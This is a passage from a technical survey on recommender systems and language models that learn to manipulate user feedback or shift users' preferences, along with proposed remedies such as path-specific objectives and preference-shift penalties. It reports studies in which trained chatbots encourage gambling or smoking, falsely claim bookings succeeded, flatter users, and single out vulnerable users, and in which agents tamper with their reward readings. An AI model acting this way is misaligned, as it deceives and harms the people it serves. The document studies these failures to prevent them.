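The panda example fails even the weaker test if the system is supposed to learn what the user will want tomorrow. The chance that she is a panda lover is zero after a day of cats and 0.4 after a day of pandas, so the expected reward function depends on the policy. This problem doesn't arise if the system is supposed to learn her original tastes, because they were fixed before it started and it can only discover them.

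Armstrong and his coauthors warn that a learning process "will almost certainly be riggable" if people can modify it while it runs. This is a problem for designers who want users to correct a recommender while using it. To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers must decide in advance what counts as the user's answer.

### Training a fresh agent each round

Another way to cut the path is to ensure that an agent never benefits from its own influence on a person. In 2022, Anthropic trained assistants in rounds. In each round, people compared one assistant's answers, and the company updated its model of their preferences, then trained a new assistant instead of continuing with the old one. It did this to make training more robust, not to prevent manipulation. According to the online analysis, it may do both, because an assistant that changes its raters' beliefs improves its successor's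 scores, not its own.

The diagram has no path from the first assistant's answers, through the raters' changed beliefs, to that assistant's reward. But the successor's reward comes from a model of ratings that people gave after reading the answers. If flattering answers put people in a generous mood, the model learns to score flattery highly, and the new assistant learns to flatter. Fitting a frozen user model to pooled logs has the same flaw. Starting afresh removes the incentive for influence that raises reward in later rounds, but influence within a single answer still affects the scores.

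Training in rounds also restricts how people and systems can interact. An assistant that needs to ask questions halfway through a task and act on the replies can't wait for the next round of training to do so.

### A personal assistant and some movable blocks

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulation to test which learning methods tamper in practice. Their motivating example is an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. It could get her hooked on addictive games, which would make her preferences easier to predict and satisfy, and so raise her ratings. They define the true reward as her satisfaction according to the idealized preferences she had before any manipulation. Anything that makes her reported feedback differ from this counts as corruption, whether she misreports what she wants or has come to want something else.

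In the simulation, the agent collects apples in a three-dimensional world. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores its reward, and the agent can pick up the blocks, so the reward channel is not secure. Moving the offset block corrupts the reading until the next update puts the block back, while moving the base block corrupts every later reading as well. Kumar and colleagues intend this corruption to represent both brief distortions of a user's feedback and lasting changes in her preferences.

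They describe how three agents behaved in a task with small apples worth 1 point and a large apple, behind a locked door, worth 10:

- An agent trained on the reward reading went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.
- An agent that learned by imitating demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone, though it scored somewhat below the demonstrator.
- An agent trained on advice about the value of each action mostly collected apples. Whenever it came close enough to a block to change the next reading, however, it picked the block up.

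The third agent was myopic because it maximized the advice at each step separately. This kept it from crossing the room to reach a block, but did not stop it from tampering when the benefit was immediate. A myopic recommender could fail in the same way if a single post can improve the rating the user is about to give.

Blocks are a crude stand-in for people, since a block has no preferences and its correct position is never in doubt. The simulation can show which learning methods give a system an incentive to alter its feedback, but it can't determine which changes in a person count as corruption.

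### Language models trained on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when its reward is ratings from simulated users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and wrote four kinds of scenario, with 28 variants and about 128,000 opening prompts in total.

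| Scenario | What the user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Help with a problem such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the harmful behavior |
| Booking assistance | A flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that the user was more likely to do it |
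| Political questions | An opinion on a political topic | Agree with the user, however extreme the view |

Training repeated the following steps:

1. The chatbot held 160 conversations in each environment.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. In most scenarios this was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For action advice it was GPT-4o-mini, which gave more realistic ratings.
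3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
4. They updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes replies with a positive label more likely and replies with a negative label less likely.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking about taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it. The same behaviors appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

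In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy talk, so they mixed in users who rated sound advice higher. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and to give harmful encouragement only to them. The descriptions didn't have to mention gullibility. The chatbot learned to target vulnerable users even faster in a version where they made up half of all users and their descriptions differed from the others' only in a preference for red over blue. When the opening prompts gave no clue, it used the conversation to identify vulnerable users, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of those with others.

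Two remedies helped only partly. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, harm in therapy conversations barely fell, though the chatbot did better on safety tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each update. In booking assistance, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not change after training, including when 2% of users were vulnerable.

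Williams and his coauthors call this behavior "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting changes, such as changes in values. A simulated user in therapy talk already wants to gamble, and the chatbot learns to approve. The model that plays the users never changes, so their preferences can't drift from one round to the next. The nudge in booking assistance comes closest to preference tampering, because a user who no longer wants to go to New York won't complain that she has no ticket. Mostly, though, the experiment shows that ratings are a poor guide to what is good for people, and that the chatbot learns to target the users whose ratings are least reliable in this way.

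It also provides little evidence about slow influence. Conversations lasted one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and the harm didn't increase significantly. They also made some conditions favor bad behavior. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the harmful action in the action-advice setting always had a good experience. The researchers argue that such feedback from a small minority of real users would be enough to produce the behavior, which is plausible, but they didn't test real users because that would be expensive and possibly unethical.

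### Larger models and a real product

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the scenarios and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest, and correlated this gap with the model's size.

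Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (correlation −0.84) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). Further tests showed that this difference depended on details of the scenarios, such as whether the prompt presents the model as a therapist and whether the model has to infer who is vulnerable. In therapy talk, larger models found replies that earned high ratings without doing much harm. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would become harmful, though a test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, predicted this well in action advice.

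The training method also matters. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt and reinforced the better ones, so a model could learn only from replies it already tended to write. Williams and his coauthors picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply a better chance of entering the training data. The newer results don't show what happens in the most capable systems, because the models were small and from 2023 and 2024.

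Companies have used this kind of reward in products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict how often users will give a chatbot's reply a "Love Reaction". Across ten updates of the chatbot, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.95. The paper recommends combining the prediction with checks on accuracy and safety, because by itself it mainly rewards a positive tone. A reply that wins people over by flattery also gets the reactions the model predicts, so the high correlation is not evidence against manipulation.

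In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. Because several things changed at once, it is not known how much the ratings contributed. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

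## Influence on preferences without any incentive

A recommender that gains nothing by changing its users' preferences can still change them, because people react to whatever it shows. If every available post changes people's opinions, the recommender will change a user's opinions whichever post it picks. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the remaining influence does little harm. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman constructed an example in which this influence does as much harm as manipulation would.

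### A sword, a mace and a frozen ranking

The maker of a mobile game wants new players to buy expensive items. One trick, described in a patent filing, is to match a beginner with a stronger player who carries such an item. The beginner loses, decides that the item was the reason, and buys one.

Suppose an algorithm picks the opponent and its reward is the money the beginner spends after the match. It then has an incentive to distort how she ranks the items. To remove that incentive, the designers instead reward it for the purchases she would be predicted to make if she still ranked the items as she did before the match. The prediction uses everything else about her as it is after the match, including what she has learned about the game.

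In the first version of the example, the shop sells a longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but works no better. The beginner knows this at first, but losing to an opponent with the flashy sword makes her overrate it. Either opponent teaches her that swords are useful. Based on her original ranking, she is predicted to buy the cheaper longsword whichever opponent she meets, so under the remedy the algorithm gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

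The second version replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is also no better than the longsword. Players handle a mace differently, so watching an opponent use one teaches the beginner mace fighting, while watching a longsword teaches her sword fighting. Her knowledge and her ranking now change together. With made-up prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the possibilities are:

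| Opponent's weapon | What she learns | Her ranking | What she spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword fighting | Original | $5 |
| Mace | Mace fighting | Overrates the mace | $20 |
| Mace | Mace fighting | Original | Never observed |

The algorithm needs the number in the last row to score the mace opponent, but no player ever supplies it. A model that attributes the extra $15 to the changed ranking predicts $5, as the designers intended, but one that attributes it to her knowledge fits the data equally well and predicts $20. A model that attributes half to each predicts $12.50, which is still more than the longsword brings. The algorithm therefore chooses the mace opponent unless the model attributes none of the extra $15 to her knowledge.

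The model that bases its prediction on her knowledge may be partly right, since someone who has learned to use a mace has a reason to buy one. The prediction is then accurate, but the algorithm still promotes the mace, and the distorted ranking is a by-product.

More varied data helps only partly. A few players will lose to a mace and keep their original ranking, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The algorithm would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist did.

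One commenter suggested freezing the player's knowledge as well. This would stop the algorithm from raising her spending by changing what she knows, but it could still match her with an opponent who takes all her possessions, which she would then have to replace. Each further variable the designers freeze makes the algorithm worse at raising sales, and the commenter pointed out that choosing opponents at random would be a simpler way to weaken it. The designers of a news recommender face the same choice if they freeze a reader's opinion of immigration but not her knowledge of it, since most articles on the subject affect both.

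### Side effect or manipulation

Everitt and colleagues accepted the example and replied that a system can influence a variable as a side effect even if it has no incentive to control it, especially when the variable and the utility are correlated. Their criterion covers only a system's instrumental goals, which is why they added "instrumental" to the concept's name.

Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that. He said that when the two are correlated, the algorithm can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the player's ranking, and then freezing the ranking doesn't have its intended effect.

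The reply is correct by the formal definition. The algorithm's score would be the same if the player's ranking had never changed, so the algorithm has no instrumental control incentive on the ranking. But "side effect" suggests something incidental, and the distortion may be why the algorithm chooses the mace. The adaptation test of Kenton and his coauthors shows how. If losing to a mace did not change players' rankings, and the ranking really drives purchases, beginners would spend $5 after either match. The model would learn this, and the algorithm would no longer favor the mace. Its policy therefore depends on how players' rankings react, as Armstrong's description implies.

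Carey's Q-learning example has a similar gap, and Everitt and colleagues describe another in their later overview of incentives, in a common design called actor-critic. The actor chooses actions to get good scores from a second part of the system, the critic. The actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, but it acts as if it had one because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward.

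### Impact incentives

A later version of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds a broader concept, the impact incentive. Carey explains that this covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent gain utility or is only a side effect.

In the earlier example of political and apolitical posts, suppose a frozen model of a mildly interested user predicts 5 clicks for political posts and 4 for apolitical ones. The system shows her political posts, and they leave her strongly interested in politics. Its score would be 5 even if her interest had stayed mild, so it has no instrumental control incentive. But the best-scoring policy still changes her preferences, and the broader concept is meant to include such effects.

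Carey also gives a graphical criterion for impact incentives, which rules them out whenever the arrows alone are enough to do so. They are not enough here, because the example has the same arrows as the diagram of the frozen user model, yet the best policy in the example changes the user. Determining whether a real recommender has this effect requires numbers as well as arrows, and one must also decide whether the effect is bad.

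### When side effects are safe

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world manipulable if deliberate actions can easily make it worse, and stable if unmotivated actions are unlikely to. They compare something that is both to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

Farquhar and his coauthors compare the distinction to the one between security and safety in computing. Making a user type a full command before deleting her files protects her against accidents but not against an intruder, who can type it too. A secret password protects against both. Removing an agent's incentive to change something is like removing the intruder, so it is most useful for things that are safe against accidents but vulnerable to deliberate attack. They regard users' preferences as a typical case.

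Whether preferences are stable is much less clear. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be, since most people can think independently and are influenced in many different directions. But they note that if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present views, would also radicalize her, a recommender that only looks for interesting content will radicalize her. They connect this case to Armstrong and Gorman's example, where the score and the harmful change are also correlated.

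A recommender with no incentive to change users' preferences can still shift them in one direction. It searches millions of posts for those with the highest predicted clicks. If such posts tend to push people the same way, the effects of thousands of them will add up, though nobody chose the direction. This differs from someone fumbling with a puzzle box, whose random pushes mostly cancel out.

A single bad outcome from ordinary behavior proves that something is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. Anything that can be manipulated is unstable under some possible behavior, since an agent could take the harmful actions by accident. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical matter and comes in degrees. They add that earlier proposals to remove incentives, including the frozen user model, relied on stability without acknowledging it.

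### A random recommender also moves preferences

Farquhar and colleagues also reran Krueger and coauthors' news site simulation, with small changes, and included a recommender that picked topics at random. Users' interests still drifted from where they had started.

The simulation's rules make influence on preferences unavoidable, because every article raises a user's interest in its topic and lowers their interest in the others. A random recommender shows every topic equally often, so it evens out the user's interests. Under these rules, a user who starts with an interest of 1 in sport and 0 in the other nine topics would have about 0.76 in sport and 0.22 in each of the others after 1,000 random articles.

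More accurate recommenders also cause more drift in this environment, whether or not they have an incentive to, because they keep showing people the same topics.

Farquhar and colleagues call the environment unstable, but stability strictly concerns changes for the worse, and they had no measure of which changes were bad. They write that, as designers, they don't really understand what desirable behavior for user preferences would be. The experiment shows only that preferences change under an assumed rule, not that the change is harmful. At least in this simulation, a random feed also influences preferences, so it can't be treated as a neutral baseline.

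### A learner that assumes its users never change

Many recommendation algorithms in use assume that each user's preferences are fixed. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyzed mathematically what happens when users' preferences do change. They studied a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm that learns after every recommendation and uses descriptions of the items and users. News and music services have used such algorithms.

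As in the simplified model of Carroll and his coauthors, the user's average response to an item is the sum of the products of its attributes, w, and her preferences, ψ. The system never observes ψ. It keeps an estimate, θ, which it refits to all her past responses after every recommendation, as though ψ had been the same throughout. It then recommends item k with probability

π(k) = exp(a·⟨wₖ, θ⟩) / Σⱼ exp(a·⟨wⱼ, θ⟩)

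where ⟨wₖ, θ⟩ is the response it expects to item k. The number a sets the balance between exploring and exploiting. At a = 0 the system recommends at random, and at very high values it nearly always recommends what it thinks she likes best.

Meanwhile each recommendation pulls her preferences toward the item:

ψₜ₊₁ = ψₜ + βₜ(w − ψₜ)

Lankireddy and his coauthors assume that early experiences shape people's tastes the most, so the sensitivity βₜ shrinks over time. They replace the random process with differential equations for its average behavior and look for the points where that behavior can settle. At each point, the estimate equals the user's actual preferences, and her preferences equal the average of the items she sees, weighted by how often she sees them.

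Much like a performatively stable model, the algorithm can therefore end up with an accurate picture of its user despite its false assumption, because the user and her recommendations have each changed to match the other.

Her final preferences depend on a. With only two topics, sport and politics, they can be worked out by hand. If a is below 2, her preferences always settle at an equal split, even if she began by caring only about sport. If a is above 2, they settle mostly on one topic, and her starting tastes largely determine which. The split is about 93% to 7% at a = 3, and about 98% to 2% at a = 4.

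The general result is similar. Lankireddy and colleagues proved that only one resting point exists when a is below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ measures the overall size of the items' attributes. As a grows large, the resting points approach single items or ties between items. In their example with three items, users with three different starting points all reach the same preferences at a = 7 but reach different preferences at a = 8. How fast the user changes relative to the algorithm affects her path but not the set of possible endpoints.

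They also state that every resting point is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out. This can't be right, because in the two-topic case an even mix is still a resting point when a is 4, but the slightest lean toward sport brings more sport, which increases the lean. The proof leaves out how the recommendations respond to changes in the estimate. The mistake doesn't affect the result about when there is only one resting point.

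When several people use the system, they also influence one another. The algorithm describes users by shared attributes, so what it learns from one person affects what it recommends to others, which then influences their preferences. People who use the system more often have more influence on the rest. Nobody in the model intends this, and the users never communicate with one another.

In this model, more exploration keeps users from narrowing to a single item, but it draws everyone toward the same mixture, so their original tastes disappear either way. This conclusion depends on the assumption that people always move toward what they see. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated partisans instead moved away from the other side when they saw its posts. Users in this model also have no lasting tastes to return to and cannot refuse a recommendation.

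### Users who click less

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, give users both of those abilities. A user's opinion x is a number from −1 to 1, such as her position for or against a bill, and x₀ is her innate opinion. At each step the platform recommends an item with position u, and she decides whether to click. Her next opinion is then:

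- αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u if she clicks
- (αx₀ + βx) / (α + β) if she doesn't

Here α is the influence of her innate opinion and β the influence of her current one. If she stops clicking, her opinion drifts back toward x₀. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that influences outside the platform cause this drift, and they cite psychological research on people's tendency to return to a baseline.

In the mathematical results, the platform always recommends the same item. It isn't maximizing anything, so it has no incentive to change the user's preferences. The opinion of a user who clicks every time still ends up at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u, with η = α/(1 − β). In the simulations, α is 0.25 and β is 0.2, so a user who starts firmly against a bill (x₀ = −1) and keeps reading articles in favor of it (u = +1) ends up in favor of it, at about 0.38.

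Mollabagher and Naghizadeh compare her with two users who react. Time runs in blocks of eight steps, and both users click on everything in the first block. One then halves her clicks each block until she stops, and her opinion returns to −1. The other clicks three fewer times in the next block whenever her opinion ends a block at least 0.1 away from her innate opinion. By the model's equations, she settles at two clicks per block.

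A user's score is her average enjoyment minus her final distance from her innate opinion, weighted equally. If every click is worth one point of enjoyment, the user who always clicks scores about −0.19, the one who quits scores 0, and the one who adapts scores about 0.12. With enough weight on enjoyment, however, always clicking scores at least as high as adapting. The platform earns the most from the user who always clicks and the least from the one who quits.

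The adaptive user is less protected than her score suggests, because she checks her opinion only at the end of each block. Two clicks move her opinion from −1 to about 0.32, and the six steps without clicking bring it back to about −0.99. If she voted on the bill right after reading the articles, she would vote for it. The example assumes a user who is very easy to persuade and almost as quick to forget, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it represents real readers.

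The strategy also requires her to know what her innate opinion was and how far she has moved from it, which is difficult for someone whose views have shifted gradually. Clicking less restores her opinion only because the model includes a pull back toward x₀. In Lankireddy and his coauthors' model, preferences change only in response to recommendations, so a user who leaves the platform keeps the preferences she had when she left.

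## Objectives and penalties meant to stop preference tampering

The adaptive user in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model has to notice and correct her own drift, but designers can instead build protection into the recommender's objective. Farquhar and colleagues use a path-specific objective, which leaves changes in users' preferences out of the score so that the system is not rewarded for causing them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) estimate how far a recommender would shift its users' preferences and penalize it for that shift.

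### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if deliberate actions can easily make it worse and it is also "subtle", meaning that designers would struggle to specify a reward for it. They give several reasons why this can be hard. It may be wrong to rank the possibilities, as with people's political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe the ranking. A reward function that punishes an agent for altering the function itself may not work, because the altered version might no longer include the punishment. The law may forbid the reward, for instance if it would encourage a trading program to move a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

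Farquhar and colleagues split the state of the Markov decision process into a robust part, s, which the system may use as a means to reward, and a delicate part, z, which it should not. In a recommender, s might be how often the user visits and z her tastes. They make this split because leaving z out of the reward function doesn't remove the incentive to change it, since a reward for clicks depends on the user's tastes even when the function doesn't include them.

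### Scoring an action along chosen paths

The method uses a definition that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001, which measures the effect of a cause along some paths in a causal graph and ignores the others. Designers keep the paths from an action to the reward that avoid the delicate state and cut those that run through it. They then score each possible action a by

E[U(a, π, Z(ā))]

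The symbols have these meanings:

- U is the total reward, such as the number of clicks.
- π is the policy that the system expects to follow after this action.
- ā is a default action that the designers choose.
- Z(ā) is the delicate state as it would have developed after the default action.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent evaluates an action using Z(a), the preferences that action would produce. The path-specific version evaluates the action's other effects as usual but imputes the preferences, filling them in from elsewhere. (The full definition also subtracts the reward for the default action, which is the same for every a and so doesn't affect the choice.) No path in the modified graph leads from the action to the preferences, so the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on them.

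In the earlier example, political posts get 8 clicks from a strongly interested user and 5 from a mildly interested one, while apolitical posts get 6 from either. If the default is apolitical posts, the imputed interest is mild, so the system shows apolitical posts, as it did with a frozen user model.

If the designers had made political posts the default, the imputed interest would be strong and the scores would be 8 and 6. The system would show political posts and leave the user strongly interested in politics. It would still have no incentive to change her, but it would serve the tastes the default would have given her. The formula works with any default, so the designers have to find one they trust.

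A path-specific objective that cuts the path through users' preferences removes the incentive to influence those preferences at every step, including the current one, which myopia does not cover. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that people usually read a post before deciding whether to like it, so a system can gain by influencing them even within a single step. The theorem in the MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues is consistent with this, since it rules out a myopic agent's control incentive on later states but not on the state that immediately follows its action.

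### Three ways to impute preferences

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the imputed preferences. Suppose an election is a month away and the user currently has a mild interest in politics.

- A policy baseline simulates how her interest would develop if a trusted policy, such as a random feed, chose her posts. In symbols, z̄ ~ p(z at step t+n | sₜ, zₜ, π̄), where z̄ is the imputed state and π̄ the trusted policy.
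- A state baseline applies a rule for how such interests usually develop, for instance that they rise by a certain amount before an election. The rule uses the current state and doesn't mention any policy.
- A fixed state assumes that her interest stays as it is, so z̄ = zₜ.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to determine what would have happened to the user under another policy. A state baseline requires only knowledge of how preferences tend to change. A fixed state requires a record of the user's present preferences, and works best when those preferences would change little anyway.

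Whichever source designers use, the imputed preferences must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the system will again have an incentive to change users' preferences. The imputed preferences also must not depend on the policy being trained, because the usual proofs that learning converges would no longer apply.

Several earlier designs fit this scheme. A counterfactual reward function uses a policy baseline, and scoring future states by the current reward function uses a fixed state. Context swapping loosely resembles the policy baseline. It evaluates a learner in an environment that another learner has shaped, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because learners eventually return to environments they have changed. The environments also diverge over time, and Farquhar and colleagues say this is why the method works badly when effects unfold over several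 steps.

### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short way, and that person's position is the delicate state. The agent can take the long way, try the short way, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, then the task ends | Reward 1, then the task ends |
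| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the task ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. With a fixed state, the path-specific agent evaluates every plan as though the person were still on the path. It therefore values the short way at 0, even after pushing the person into the river, so it takes the long way and earns 1.

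The researchers also scored the agents on a second measure, hidden from both, that deducts 11 for barging. The standard agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1. In a setting this simple, designers could have put the deduction into the reward function, but they would need to know how bad the change was. Nobody can specify that for a change in a user's political beliefs.

They also tested a path-specific agent that took a random action 10% of the time. It occasionally knocked the person into the river by accident and then deliberately took the short way. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary reward and 0.9 on the hidden score. An agent that refused the short way even after an accident would have done worse on both. A recommender of this type would likewise not try to change a user's taste in music, but it would adjust its recommendations if she discovered jazz through a friend.

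The payoffs in the example include no penalty for delay, so barging and then taking the long way would score 1, the same as taking the long way immediately. The agent has no reason to barge, but designers would have to add a small penalty for delay to discourage it from doing so.

### The news site with path-specific scoring

Farquhar and colleagues then tried the method on the simulated news site of Krueger and his coauthors, again with ten user types, ten article types and 20 neural networks under population-based training. They ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each.

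They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the grounds that a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. The networks still learned from users' actual responses. Only the score that population-based training used to compare them was different, and the researchers computed it in three ways:

- The fixed state used the interests that users had at the start.
- The policy baseline used the interests they would have developed under a random recommender.
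- The state baseline assumed that each user's favorite topic became slightly more appealing at every step.

By the end of training, users' interests had drifted less under all three versions than under ordinary population-based training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not drop meaningfully, and the extra calculations lengthened training by less than 15%. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as the researchers had intended.

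Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning, and inaccurate networks cause less drift. Like some other methods that hinder learning, it later made the networks more accurate, and they ended up causing more drift.

Some drift remained under every method, including random recommendations, so the informative comparison is with ordinary population-based training. It suggests that part of the drift came from selection rewarding networks for changing their users. The researchers could compute the counterfactual interests exactly because they wrote the rule by which interests change, but a real platform can't do this.

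The treatment of loyalty is also debatable. Krueger and his coauthors considered it cheating for a news recommender to become more accurate by replacing its readers with more predictable ones. In the later experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a network could still benefit from doing this because loyalty counted as robust. The method protects only what designers label delicate, and they call that choice a complicated ethical decision.

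### Why experiments cannot supply the score

A company could try to estimate the path-specific score by showing different feeds to randomly chosen users. Farquhar and colleagues explain that this generally fails for effects that unfold over several steps, because of a 2005 theorem by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. The method fails when an action affects a variable that then influences the reward both along a path the designers keep and along one they cut.

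Loyalty is such a variable. If good recommendations make a user more loyal, she visits more often and clicks more, and those extra clicks should count toward the score. But she also sees more articles, which changes her tastes, and the effect of that change on her clicks shouldn't count. The score therefore depends on how much she would click if she were loyal but her tastes had developed as though she had never become loyal, which nobody can observe.

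A small example shows why more data wouldn't help. Suppose the share of users who become loyal is half under a new feed and also half under the default feed. Loyal users always come to like sport, and a user clicks only if she is loyal and likes sport. In one possible world, the same people become loyal under either feed. In another, the people who become loyal under one feed are exactly those who would not under the other.

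An experiment gives identical results in both worlds. Under either feed, half the users become loyal, half like sport and half click. The path-specific score differs between the worlds because it combines each user's loyalty under the new feed with her tastes under the default. In the world where the same users become loyal under both feeds, those users also like sport under the default, so the score is half a click per user. In the other world, the users who become loyal under the new feed would not like sport under the default, so the score is zero.

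To tell the worlds apart, the company would have to know how the same person would have responded to both feeds from the same starting point. Showing her one feed and then the other doesn't work, because she has already changed by the time the second begins. The problem doesn't arise over a single step, before her loyalty has had time to affect her tastes.

Designers can get around this with assumptions, for example that a person's responses in the two situations are statistically independent. In a simulation, they can build the assumption in. Sometimes they could calculate a range for the score with weaker assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues add that all three of their approximations remove the incentive even when the resulting estimates of the score are bad, because the imputed preferences never depend on the action.

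That reassurance has the same limit as the frozen user model. The system also needs to predict how a user with the imputed preferences would respond to each post. If engineers fit those predictions to pooled logs, past changes in users can affect the score, as they did with the panda posts.

### Estimating preferences from choices

Carroll and colleagues want designers to know how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. As in their simplified model, an item's value to a user is x·u, where x lists the item's features and u lists the weight she gives each one. The recommender shows her a list of items, called a slate, and she picks one. Nobody observes u, so their method has to infer it from her picks.

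To do this, it assumes a choice rule. The probability that she picks an item is proportional to the item's share of the slate multiplied by

exp(β · x·u)

where β measures how consistently she picks what she likes. A user with a weight of 0.2 on politics and 0.6 on sport, who sees equal amounts of each, picks sport about 60% of the time if β is 1 and 83% of the time if β is 4.

The method trains a neural network on old records as follows:

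1. The network takes the slates a user has seen and the picks she has made so far, and returns a probability for each set of preferences she might now have.
2. The choice rule turns those probabilities into a prediction of her pick from the next slate.
3. Training adjusts the network to make the pick she actually made more likely.

The network never receives a user's true preferences, but it can predict her picks well only by tracking how those preferences change. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method has the recommender choose a slate and the network simulate the user's pick, adds both to the history, and repeats. Many such simulations give a forecast of how preferences would change across a group of users.

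A longtime user's preferences may already have shifted under the old recommender. The researchers therefore trained another network to infer her initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to simulate how those initial preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

The estimates depend on the choice rule. A user with weights of 0.8 and 2.4 and a β of 1 would make the same picks as the user with weights of 0.2 and 0.6 and a β of 4, so it is impossible to tell from choices alone whether someone has strong tastes and picks erratically or has weak tastes and picks consistently. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that specifying the rule for real people would be challenging. In their simulation, the estimates stayed reasonably accurate when the rule was somewhat wrong and got worse as the error grew.

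### A penalty for leaving the safe region

Forecasting a preference shift doesn't determine whether it is bad. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, rather than defining bad ones. A recommender that moves users far from all of the safe shifts deserves suspicion. An early version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), describes a trust region where designers believe the system's behavior is safe.

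They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because people change their minds for good reasons. The other is "natural preference shifts", the changes that would occur under a random recommender. Ideally, they would have used the preference changes of someone who could examine all the available content and choose freely, but no such person exists. A random feed at least removes the recommender's control over what the user sees.

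The measure of distance compares how much a user values her picks under her actual preferences with how much she would have valued them under the safe ones:

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item she picks at step t, uₜ is her preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is her preferences at that step under the baseline. The training objective is her total engagement minus a multiple of D for each baseline. Since D includes her engagement, the objective simplifies to a weighted sum of the value of her picks under her actual, initial and natural preferences. The researchers gave all three equal weight.

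Suppose the user who begins with 0.2 on politics and 0.6 on sport would move to 0.7 on politics after seeing political posts, or to 0.4 after seeing a random feed. If we ignore the time the shift takes, recommending politics scores 0.7 under the preferences that political posts would produce, 0.2 under her initial preferences and 0.4 under those a random feed would produce, for a total of 1.3. Sport scores 0.6 under all three, for a total of 1.8, so the penalized system chooses sport. A system rewarded for engagement alone would choose politics, because 0.7 is higher than 0.6.

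The penalty weakens the incentive to tamper but doesn't rule tampering out. If political posts could raise her weight on politics to 1.3, politics would score 1.9 and the system would choose it again. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats preference change as a control problem and proposes caps on how far preferences may diverge from what they would be under a baseline policy, both in total and in a single step. A system can't exceed a cap in exchange for extra clicks, but the cap is only as reliable as the estimates it is based on.

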